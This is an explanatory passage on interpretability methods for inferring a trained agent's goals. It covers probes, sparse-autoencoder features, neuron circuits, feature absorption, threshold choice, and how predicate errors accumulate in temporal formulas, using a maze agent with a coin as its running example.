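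A probe can only find what the investigator thought to label, so she won't get a predicate for "keep moving right" unless she has already thought of it.

Another problem with non-linear probes is that they can compute a property that the network does not represent in that form. In the Othello experiments, non-linear probes read the colours of the discs almost perfectly, although the network seems to store each disc as "mine" or "yours". High accuracy from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network draws the same distinction.

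An SAE can offer candidates that nobody had thought of, but it learns to reconstruct activations, so the features it finds may not be the ones that affect actions. Suppose an activation has a component of strength s along some direction of length 1, and no other feature overlaps with it. If the SAE assigns this direction a strength of f, the direction contributes (s − f)² + λf to the loss. The best choice is f = s − λ/2 if s is greater than λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the SAE does best by ignoring any component weaker than 0.25, even one that determines whether the agent turns left or right. A strong component for the background colour gets a feature even if it has no effect on behaviour.

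One remedy is to change the objective. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, added a third term to the loss:

```
‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁ + α‖G(f) − ℓ‖²
```

Here ℓ is the list of scores that the agent gives to its possible actions, G is a linear function, trained with the SAE, that predicts these scores from the features, and α is set to 0.1. This training penalizes the SAE for dropping a weak component that decides the action, but it also makes it less surprising if the features track actions.

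### Are single neurons good enough?

SAEs became popular largely because neurons looked too polysemantic to study. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their small model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Several results from 2026 suggest neurons are more usable than this.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The neurons discussed here are the units inside the MLP.

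Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units control a simple grammatical choice in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" rather than "do". They ranked units by their estimated influence on the choice and kept the top ones, which they called the circuit. They then set every other unit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

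```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))
```

In this formula, m(model) is the preference in the full model, m(circuit) is the preference with only the circuit intact, and m(none) is the preference with every unit at its average. If these are 4, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and keeping the rest intact. If the circuit is good, the score should then be near zero.

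About 200 MLP neurons achieved nearly perfect scores on both measures, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. Their small size depended on a better method for estimating influence and on measuring neurons inside the MLP. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output needed about 100 times as many units. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of SAEs, which leaves out part of what the model computes.

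But a small circuit can still be hard to understand, and the main test covered four sentence templates for a single grammatical rule. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata studies understanding more directly by treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

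*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives measurements for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert blocks, the parts that the model switches on selectively for each token, raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given only a short description of a neuron, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Stronger activations affected the model more, and the researchers could describe them more precisely. This is encouraging for predicates, which can use a high threshold to select only strong activations.

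The reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. According to the reply, the original test also left one always-active part of the model untouched. With that part counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than the original 8% or so. These neurons support all of the model's predictions, and a particular goal could involve far fewer. Still, the totals suggest that browsing through neurons is not a practical way to find the relevant ones in a large model.

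It also matters whether we interpret a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) took the second approach and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have little in common.

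A predicate based on this neuron would be true in both contexts. It might work as "the next word is probably John", but not as "the topic is computer security". The 1% figure also covers only concepts contributed at the same moment. A neuron might still contribute different concepts at different moments, which would be just as bad for a predicate whose meaning has to stay fixed throughout a trace.

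### Where in the network to read

Perceptual features are usually weak evidence about goals, because agents with different goals need many of the same ones. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the wall both have to detect the lava. The agent that wants the wall may even represent the coin accurately while running past it. Features close to the point where the network selects its action are more informative, because a distinction that never reaches that point cannot affect what the agent does.

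However, the last few activations before the output may mostly restate the action, such as "the agent moves left next", which is true of agents with many different goals. The most useful feature for a goal hypothesis would describe a situation or outcome, such as the coin being within reach, and would be active where the network selects an action.

The layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the one where it matters most. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal research blog, located the layers where a concept separates most cleanly from its opposite, then tried removing the concept there and just after. In 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept, removal did more damage just after this region, where the concept's direction had stopped changing. For negation in GPT-2-XL, removal at the peak left 59% of the separation intact, compared with 31%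 one layer later. But the pattern held for only 44.1% of the combinations involving Gemma models, so trying several layers is safer than relying on a rule.

Some features within a layer may also be more relevant to deliberate choices than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models maintain a privileged set of representations that they can put into words and use in flexible reasoning, on top of much more automatic processing. These representations are a natural place to look for a goal that a model pursues by reasoning about it, though a goal it pursues through habit might not appear there.

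**Token or time step.** A transformer computes a separate activation for every position in its input, so a single moment in a game can come with hundreds of activations. Tan and colleagues read only the positions where their agent chooses a coordinate or a bucket for its next move. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, with separate positions for image patches, instruction words and parts of the coming action. A bowl feature that is active at an image patch could mean that the bowl is visible, while the same feature at an action position might have more to do with the robot's plans.

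Averaging the positions loses this information. Swann and colleagues earlier averaged all the positions in a frame and classed at most one in ten features as general. Most fired only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues trained their SAEs on each position separately and found many features that kept their meaning in new episodes.

**Policy or value head.** Game-playing networks often have a shared body and several output sections, called heads. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has a policy head for the next move, a value head for the chances of a win, draw or loss, and a third head for the number of moves left. A feature in the shared body might serve any of them. In CoinRun, the critic's values suggested that the goal was the wall, but the agent's behaviour did not, so an investigator who took features from the value side would have been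 more likely to conclude that it was the wall. To learn what the agent acts to bring about, it makes sense to start with features that feed the policy head.

### Features in agents that play games and move robots

Tan and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which moves the game accepts. For example, triangles belong in bucket 3 under the first rule and in bucket 2 under the second. The game shows the agent whether each move is accepted, but not which rule is active. The agent often tries one rule first and switches to the other if the game rejects the move.

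The researchers trained an SAE on the agent's activations and compared its features with human concepts, such as "the agent is choosing a triangle". They selected the features that were at least 80% precise for each concept, meaning that the concept was true in at least 80% of the cases in which the feature was active. Then they asked how often at least one of the selected features was active when the concept was true, and how precise the features were as a group:

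| Concepts | Share of true cases covered | Precision of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen object | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

The features had full coverage for buckets, but their combined precision was low. When at least one feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only about half the time. A group's precision can be this low even when each feature is precise by itself. Suppose ten features are all active in the same 80 true cases, and each is also active in eight false cases of its own. Each feature is 91% precise, but together they cover 80 true and 80 false cases, so the group is only 50% precise. Anyone who builds a predicate by joining features with "or" therefore has to measure the precision of the combination.

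Some single features were easier to interpret. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was testing one of the rules. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which was consistently correct. These features capture parts of a strategy that a feature for only "circle" or "bucket 1" would miss. But the task had only two closely related rules, and the extra term in the loss encouraged the SAE to keep information about actions.

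Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter matching procedure on three robot policies, OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5. They fixed a list of concepts before examining any activations. State concepts described the situation, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decision concepts described the coming movement, such as "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if it met minimum levels of precision and recall, where recall is the share of the concept's true cases in which the feature is active. They accepted the name only if the feature passed again on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9.

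For OpenVLA, the new episodes included unfamiliar starting positions and a task the researchers had not used in any earlier step. Features for both kinds of concept passed. The same procedure found no names for OpenVLA's neurons, for random directions or for an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy. In π0.5, neurons matched one of the decisions tied to a particular step of the coming movement, while SAE features matched six. This qualifies the results on neurons in language models, because a neuron that someone can describe after studying it may still fail to match a concept the investigator chose in advance.

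The named features can help distinguish between causes of failures that look the same from outside. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged where the bowl is or decided to close too early. If the feature for "the gripper closes next" is active but the one for "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy decided too early. But their automatic diagnoses were much less reliable than the names, identifying the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the list of concepts.

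On the physical robot, a linear probe detected every concept on the list, so SAE features are not necessarily the best way to detect something the investigator can already name. The main advantage of an SAE is that it can reveal unexpected concepts, but the researchers gave this up by discarding features that matched nothing on the list. An investigator could instead study the unmatched features, label examples of anything interesting and train a probe for it.

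Researchers can also select features by whether the attempt succeeded or failed. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten household tasks. For each feature, they looked at the 30 attempts in which it was most strongly active. Of these, 28 succeeded for one feature and 29 failed for another. Manual inspection linked the failure feature to the robot staying almost still near its target.

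A vision-language model then described what happened when such features became active. The researchers tested the descriptions on new clips using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The descriptions averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions and 0.5 for chance, though one scored only 0.42.

This method needs no list of concepts, but a feature that predicts failure may have little to do with what the robot is trying to do. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at putting away a book and only 12% of attempts at putting two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that only detects the stove scene could be mistaken for a failure feature. The features also came from the first layer and were averaged over the image positions, which makes them more likely to represent the scene than a decision.

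In chess, Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to build the connection with choice into the SAE itself. He paired activations from Leela Chess Zero for a good continuation with those for a worse one from the same position. The SAE had one set of features, c, for what the two continuations share and another, d, for what distinguishes them. To separate the sets, he added this to the loss:

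```
‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁
```

The plus and minus signs mark the two continuations, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The first part is smallest when the shared features agree, and the second is smallest when no distinguishing feature is active for both continuations.

Poupart found features that seemed to concern the safety of pieces and threats by rooks, but he hand-picked these examples. A probe that used the distinguishing features to tell good continuations from worse ones had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.566. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds were equally common. The method suits the study of goals because it looks for what separates the plans an agent prefers from those it rejects, but so far the features barely separate them.

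### Features that training did not create

Choosing the features that are easiest to describe is risky, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

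In many settings, the explanation scores for trained and random models were similar. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar too. In a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared, the explanation scores fell to near chance.

A likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about its input. A feature that responds only to the word "coin" is easy to explain, and an SAE can find it even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over words using its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on word i. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract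 features. In random models, features stayed specific to one or a few words.

The problem is less severe in some settings. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The robot study also found no named features in its untrained copy of OpenVLA. A feature may therefore be less likely to match a fixed concept on new episodes by accident than to fit a plausible explanation written afterwards.

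Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistical methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

For the maze agent, one such alternative is that a supposed coin feature only passes on the position of yellow pixels. To test this, the investigator can randomise the agent's parameters, show the random network the same recordings and repeat the whole search. If she finds an equally good coin feature in the random network, she has no evidence that the agent learned to represent coins, even if the original feature tracks them perfectly.

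## Turning activations into true-or-false statements

An SAE feature or a probe gives a number at every moment, but a formula requires *coin* to be either true or false. To convert the numbers, the investigator picks a threshold, decides how to combine several readings from the same moment, and checks the resulting predicate against cases where she already knows the answer.

### Setting the threshold

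Suppose she takes 1,000 moments from a variety of mazes, and the recordings show the agent touching the coin in 50 of them. She tries three thresholds on feature 17, which seems to respond to the coin:

| Threshold | Coin moments detected (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 95 | 34% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 45 | 19 | 70% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 97% | 0.74 |

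The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is highest at a threshold of 1. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a formula may be much more sensitive to one kind of error than to the other.

She should include near misses among the labelled cases, such as yellow objects that are not coins, because almost any feature will look precise if most of the 950 other moments show empty corridors. She should also prefer easy cases, where the agent is unlikely to be wrong about its surroundings. Otherwise, a feature that accurately tracks the agent's mistaken representation of its surroundings will look like a bad detector.

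With a language model, she also has to combine the readings from all the tokens in a step. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a text as positive if the feature is active at any token. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the highest activation in the document, which is the same rule once a threshold is applied. This rule catches brief signals but also produces more false positives. If a feature fires falsely on 0.1% of tokens, and these errors are independent, it will do so at least once in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% of 100-token steps. Averaging can hide brief signals, since a strength of 10 at one token becomes 0.1 when the other 99 readings are zero. Reading one fixed position, such as the last token before the model acts, avoids both problems if the information is available there. Whichever rule she uses, she has to measure the error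 rates after applying it to whole steps.

### How errors add up over an episode

Even a predicate that is right 95% of the time can make "eventually p" unreliable, because "eventually p" is true if p is true even once. Suppose p never holds during a 50-step episode, but the predicate fires falsely on 5% of steps. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so "eventually p" comes out true by mistake 92% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the mistake rate falls to 4.9%.

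| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |

"Always p" has the opposite problem, because one missed case makes it false. If p holds at all 50 steps but the predicate misses it 5% of the time, the formula is wrongly false in 92% of episodes. Negation swaps the two kinds of error, so a single false alarm from the lava predicate makes "always not lava" false even if the agent avoided lava for the whole episode.

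The threshold with the best F1 score is therefore a poor choice for "eventually coin". At a threshold of 1, the false alarm rate is 2% per step, and the formula comes out true in 64% of the 50-step episodes in which the agent never touches the coin. A threshold of 2 reduces that 64% to about 5%, but the predicate then misses 40% of the steps in which the agent is touching the coin. If the episode ends as soon as the agent touches the coin, there is only one such step, so 40% of successes look like failures. If the agent stays on the coin for five steps and the misses are independent, only 1% of successes do.

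She could also require the feature to stay above the threshold for two steps in a row. If false alarms occur independently on 5% of steps, this cuts the chance of a false alarm during a 50-step episode from 92% to 11%, but it makes the predicate useless for events that last one step.

In practice, errors at different steps are rarely independent. If feature 17 responds to a yellow sticker, it will keep firing as long as the sticker is in view, so requiring it to fire two steps in a row will not help. But the errors then bunch together in a few episodes. A false alarm rate of 5% per step could mean that the predicate is wrong throughout 5% of episodes and right throughout the rest. Then "eventually p" is wrong in only 5% of episodes. The investigator should therefore measure errors on whole episodes as well as on single steps. She also needs a lot of data to establish a very low error rate.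 To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 independent negative cases with no false alarms.

### False alarms from features with several meanings

Polysemantic features can cause false alarms. If feature 17 responds to both coins and stickers, the predicate *coin* means "coin or sticker". Raising the threshold helps only if stickers activate the feature more weakly than coins do. Otherwise, the investigator can look for another feature that responds only to stickers and define *coin* as "feature 17 is above its threshold and the sticker feature is not". This removes some false alarms, but the predicate will miss a coin whenever the sticker feature fires on it by mistake.

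It is better to start by discarding features that badly mix unrelated meanings. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives a language model a set of texts, each with its most strongly activating span marked, and asks whether the marked spans have the same meaning or function. The model is instructed to reject features that mix unrelated meanings, even if the surrounding contexts look similar, and to be wary of vague descriptions such as "things" or "important words". An investigator who does this by hand should also look at moderate activations, because a second meaning may appear only there.

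An SAE can also create a false alarm by merging related concepts. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when an SAE gets a lower training loss by using one shared direction for a family of concepts, such as "fruit", than by using separate directions for apples, bananas and pears. In their model, k members of the family are active at once, α is the size of what distinguishes each member, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. The shared direction gives the lower loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1). With α = 1, this threshold is 2 for two active members and about 1.1 for ten. If an SAE merges coins and gems into a single "prize" feature, no threshold on that feature will reliably separate them.

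### Missed cases from absorption

Missed cases can come from feature absorption, a less obvious defect in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that the sparsity penalty causes this whenever one concept implies another. For example, every token for the word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" can fire in place of the general "starts with S" feature.

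To see why, suppose the network represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0) and whatever is specific to "short" by (0, 1). The activation for the word "short" is then (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose instead that the SAE has a "short" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two. It can reconstruct the activation with that feature alone, at a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of only 0.71. The penalty is this low only if the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short", so the encoder learns to make an exception for that word.

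Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect artificially. They generated activations from four known features and trained a four-feature SAE on those activations. When the known features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

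They then looked for it in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", which the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only slightly similar to that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth as similar as the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers took out the part of its direction that matched the probe and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared.

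Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several features together absorb the main one.

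Newer training methods reduce feature absorption. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the SAE's training that encourages consistency across samples. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, absorption scores fell from 0.20 for a standard SAE to 0.04 at the strongest setting, while a measure of interpretability hardly changed. However, the test was about spelling, and the features in a goal hypothesis may involve less tidy hierarchies.

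In the maze, an SAE might have a general coin feature and a separate feature for a coin next to lava. If the second absorbs the first, the predicate *coin* is false every time the agent collects a coin beside lava. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't want coins in dangerous places, because her predicate misses the ones it collects there. Collecting more steps or more episodes of the same kind won't correct this error, because the feature misses the same situation every time.

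To find the absorbing feature, she can train a linear probe for the property, collect the cases that the probe detects and the original feature misses, and see which other features are active there. She can then define *coin* as "either feature is active" and measure the precision of the combination. But if she has enough labels to train the probe, she may prefer to use the probe itself, because no SAE feature in the study by Chanin and colleagues matched the probe's F1 score.

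### How often features miss cases they should detect

The spelling test requires a concept with known labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that works without such labels, described in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

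A low score could mean that the new passages did not match the examples, so the researchers checked this with human judges who did not know where each passage came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than the passages.

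Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. A larger dictionary therefore gives more specific candidates, but they are less reliable on average. Features with good descriptions can also have low sensitivity. Among 1,347 features of a million-feature SAE with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

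These averages may be optimistic for many features. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when they shortened the passages, which removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. A feature that detects a long-term plan might well be rare or depend on a long context.

Even a sensitivity of 0.93 is too low for some formulas. If a predicate detects p at each step with a probability of 0.93, and the misses are independent, "always p" comes out true in under 3% of 50-step episodes in which p holds throughout. The same predicate can be sensitive enough for "eventually p" if p holds for several steps.

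### Keeping probabilities instead of labels

A threshold treats a strength just above it and a strength ten times as high in the same way. Instead of deciding at every step whether *coin* is true, the investigator can keep the probability that it is. This requires allowing for how rare the event is. If a detector has a given sensitivity (the chance that it fires when the event happens) and specificity (the chance that it stays silent when the event does not happen), Bayes' rule gives:

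```
P(event | it fires) =
        sensitivity × prior
  ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────
  sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)
```

The prior is the probability of the event before looking at the detector. In Parac and colleagues' example, an office map has 108 squares and two coffee machines, so the prior for being at a coffee machine is 2/108. Even with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine when the detector fires is only 0.65, because false alarms on the other 106 squares make up about a third of all detections.

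A reward machine can use such probabilities to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each state it could be in. In the coffee task, after one detection, the belief is about 0.65 that the agent has coffee and 0.35 that it does not. Each later reading updates the belief, so a single false alarm no longer moves the machine irreversibly to the wrong state.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine itself from uncertain labels. In the 2026 version, the algorithm samples ten definite traces from each episode's label probabilities. It then searches for a small reward machine that explains most of these traces. The penalty for failing to explain a trace is larger if that trace was sampled often. An unlikely false alarm appears in few of the sampled traces, so the algorithm can ignore it with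 little penalty.

The 2024 version learned machines for grid-world tasks, and agents that used them did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. The 2026 version extends this to neural-network policies and to a game with continuously moving balls. In the coffee task, it matched the handcrafted machine even when the coffee detector was right only 80% of the time, although learning took longer. A method that treated every label as correct did well with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones.

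With detectors that were right 80% of the time, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, somewhat worse with four and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without any label errors falls exponentially with the length of the task.

They also compared belief tracking with thresholds on the probabilities. In the coffee task with 80% reliable detectors, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every event because no single reading could make an event that probable, so the algorithm learned nothing.

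The experiment closest to internal predicates replaced the artificial detectors with trained linear classifiers, which read the agent's observations. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. With these classifiers, agents performed below the optimum whether the machines were learned or handcrafted. Keeping probabilities makes better use of a weak detector but cannot recover information the detector missed.

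Treating each reading as new evidence can also create false confidence. In one of their examples, the agent stays on the same square and the detector keeps giving the same reading. The belief that the agent has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 in two further steps, although nothing new has happened. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect of this in their experiments. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found that both thresholds and independent updates could perform badly in a simulated gold-digging task when labels were wrong. A version that accounted for how the labels depended on each other over time was much more robust.

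For the maze agent, suppose *coin* has a prior of 2% at each step, and the feature detects it with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the feature fires once in 50 steps, a hard label makes "eventually coin" true. With probabilities, the step where it fires has a 28% chance of being a real coin moment, and each other step has a chance of about 0.1%. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability of "eventually coin" is 1 − 0.72 × 0.999⁴⁹, or about 32%. The investigator can then count the episode as weak evidence rather than as a success.

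Only part of Prob-IRM applies to inferring goals, because it assumes that the learner knows for certain whether each episode ended in success. An investigator studying a trained agent's goals is trying to find that out. She can use the label probabilities and the belief tracking, but she needs another way to choose between machines. She also has to re-estimate the prior for each new kind of maze, since the same activation is weaker evidence for a coin where coins are rarer.

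### Naming what the predicate means

A formula such as "eventually f₁₇ > 1" is precise, but readers learn very little from it. To name the feature, researchers usually collect inputs that activate it and ask a language model for a short description. Showing the model weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest ones helps. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* groups its examples by activation strength and adds some that don't activate the feature.

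A second model then uses the description to make predictions, and the score depends on how accurate they are. Three versions of this test are common:

- **Simulation:** the model predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token or text.
- **Detection:** the model predicts which texts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

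These scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Language models that read the descriptions had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, which is the average of their accuracy on texts that activated the feature and their accuracy on texts that did not. A simple rule that did not use the descriptions scored 0.969.

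The rule counted marked tokens. According to Chen's reconstruction, texts that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. The rule required the counts for the inactive texts, but a similar rule without them still scored 0.905.

Descriptions can still help predict activations. On a test Chen built without these clues, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong, but a high score means little without a comparison to shuffled descriptions and to simple rules on the same examples.

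Even an accurate label may fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. Of these features, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The experts' notes show that some of these differed in important ways, such as being active mainly in algebra or in scientific texts.

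Two predicates with the same name can therefore behave differently in a formula. If one coin feature responds to a coin in view and another to a coin the agent is touching, swapping them changes the goal. McCann proposes testing whether a name distinguishes a feature from the features most similar to it. A judge sees one text that activates only the feature and another that activates only a similar feature, then uses the name to pick the text that activates the named feature. A name that fits both equally well scores about 0.5, which is chance. McCann did not run this test on machine-written names, so the case for its benefit still rests on argument.

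Describing a feature by its effects can also help. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests whether a description predicts both the inputs that activate the feature and the outputs that become more likely when researchers stimulate it. This could distinguish a feature that only detects a coin from one that steers the agent towards it.

Sometimes no short name fits a feature. The investigator can still evaluate the formula, because the threshold determines when the predicate is true. She can keep the label "feature 17" and attach examples, including near misses that do not activate the feature. People may learn to recognise the concept from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts. Tian and colleagues found something similar with a language model that wrote new passages meant to activate a feature. In preliminary experiments, its passages were less likely to activate the feature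 when it received automatic descriptions along with the examples, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

She can test whether people understand such a feature by asking them to predict when it will be active in new mazes. If they cannot, the formula may still predict the agent's behaviour, but she cannot yet say what outcome it describes, and labelling the feature with the nearest familiar word would hide that.

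### Wanting the coin or wanting the activation

Even if feature 17 has a good name, "the agent wants feature 17 to be true" can mean two things. On the world reading, the agent wants to be touching the coin, which is the situation the feature tracks. On the activation reading, it wants the feature to be active, whatever the cause. Both readings predict that the agent will go to the coin in ordinary mazes, so its behavior there can't distinguish them, just as its behavior in training couldn't distinguish the coin from the wall as its goal.

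*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives an example of a signal that can occur without the outcome it stands for. The study examined networks trained to predict rewards, rather than an agent's internal features. In its grid world, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached and covered a green goal block. The network appeared to have learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. This worked in training because the agent hid the block by standing on it. When the researchers removed the block, the network still output a reward close to 1.

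Agents trained on this learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made all the goal blocks disappear, because the learned reward would encourage the agent to go to that object instead of a goal. They did not run this experiment, but it is an example of the kind of situation an investigator needs.

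For the maze agent, she could use a picture of a coin. She first checks that the picture activates feature 17, then places it closer to the agent than the real coin. If the agent goes to the picture, it may just have mistaken the picture for a coin, which is compatible with both readings. The picture is informative only if the agent can tell it from a real coin and feature 17 still activates.

| Situation | World reading predicts | Activation reading predicts |
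|---|---|---|
| Real coin only | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Nearer picture that the agent mistakes for a coin | goes to the picture | goes to the picture |
| Nearer picture that the agent recognises as a picture | passes it and goes to the coin | goes to the picture |
| Nearer switch that the agent knows will activate feature 17 | ignores it and goes to the coin | uses the switch |

She could check whether the agent recognises the picture by using mazes where only a real coin opens a door the agent needs to pass through. If the agent reliably takes the coin there, it can tell the coin from the picture. She also needs to confirm that the picture still activates feature 17 once the agent has recognised it. If it doesn't, the third situation no longer distinguishes between the readings.

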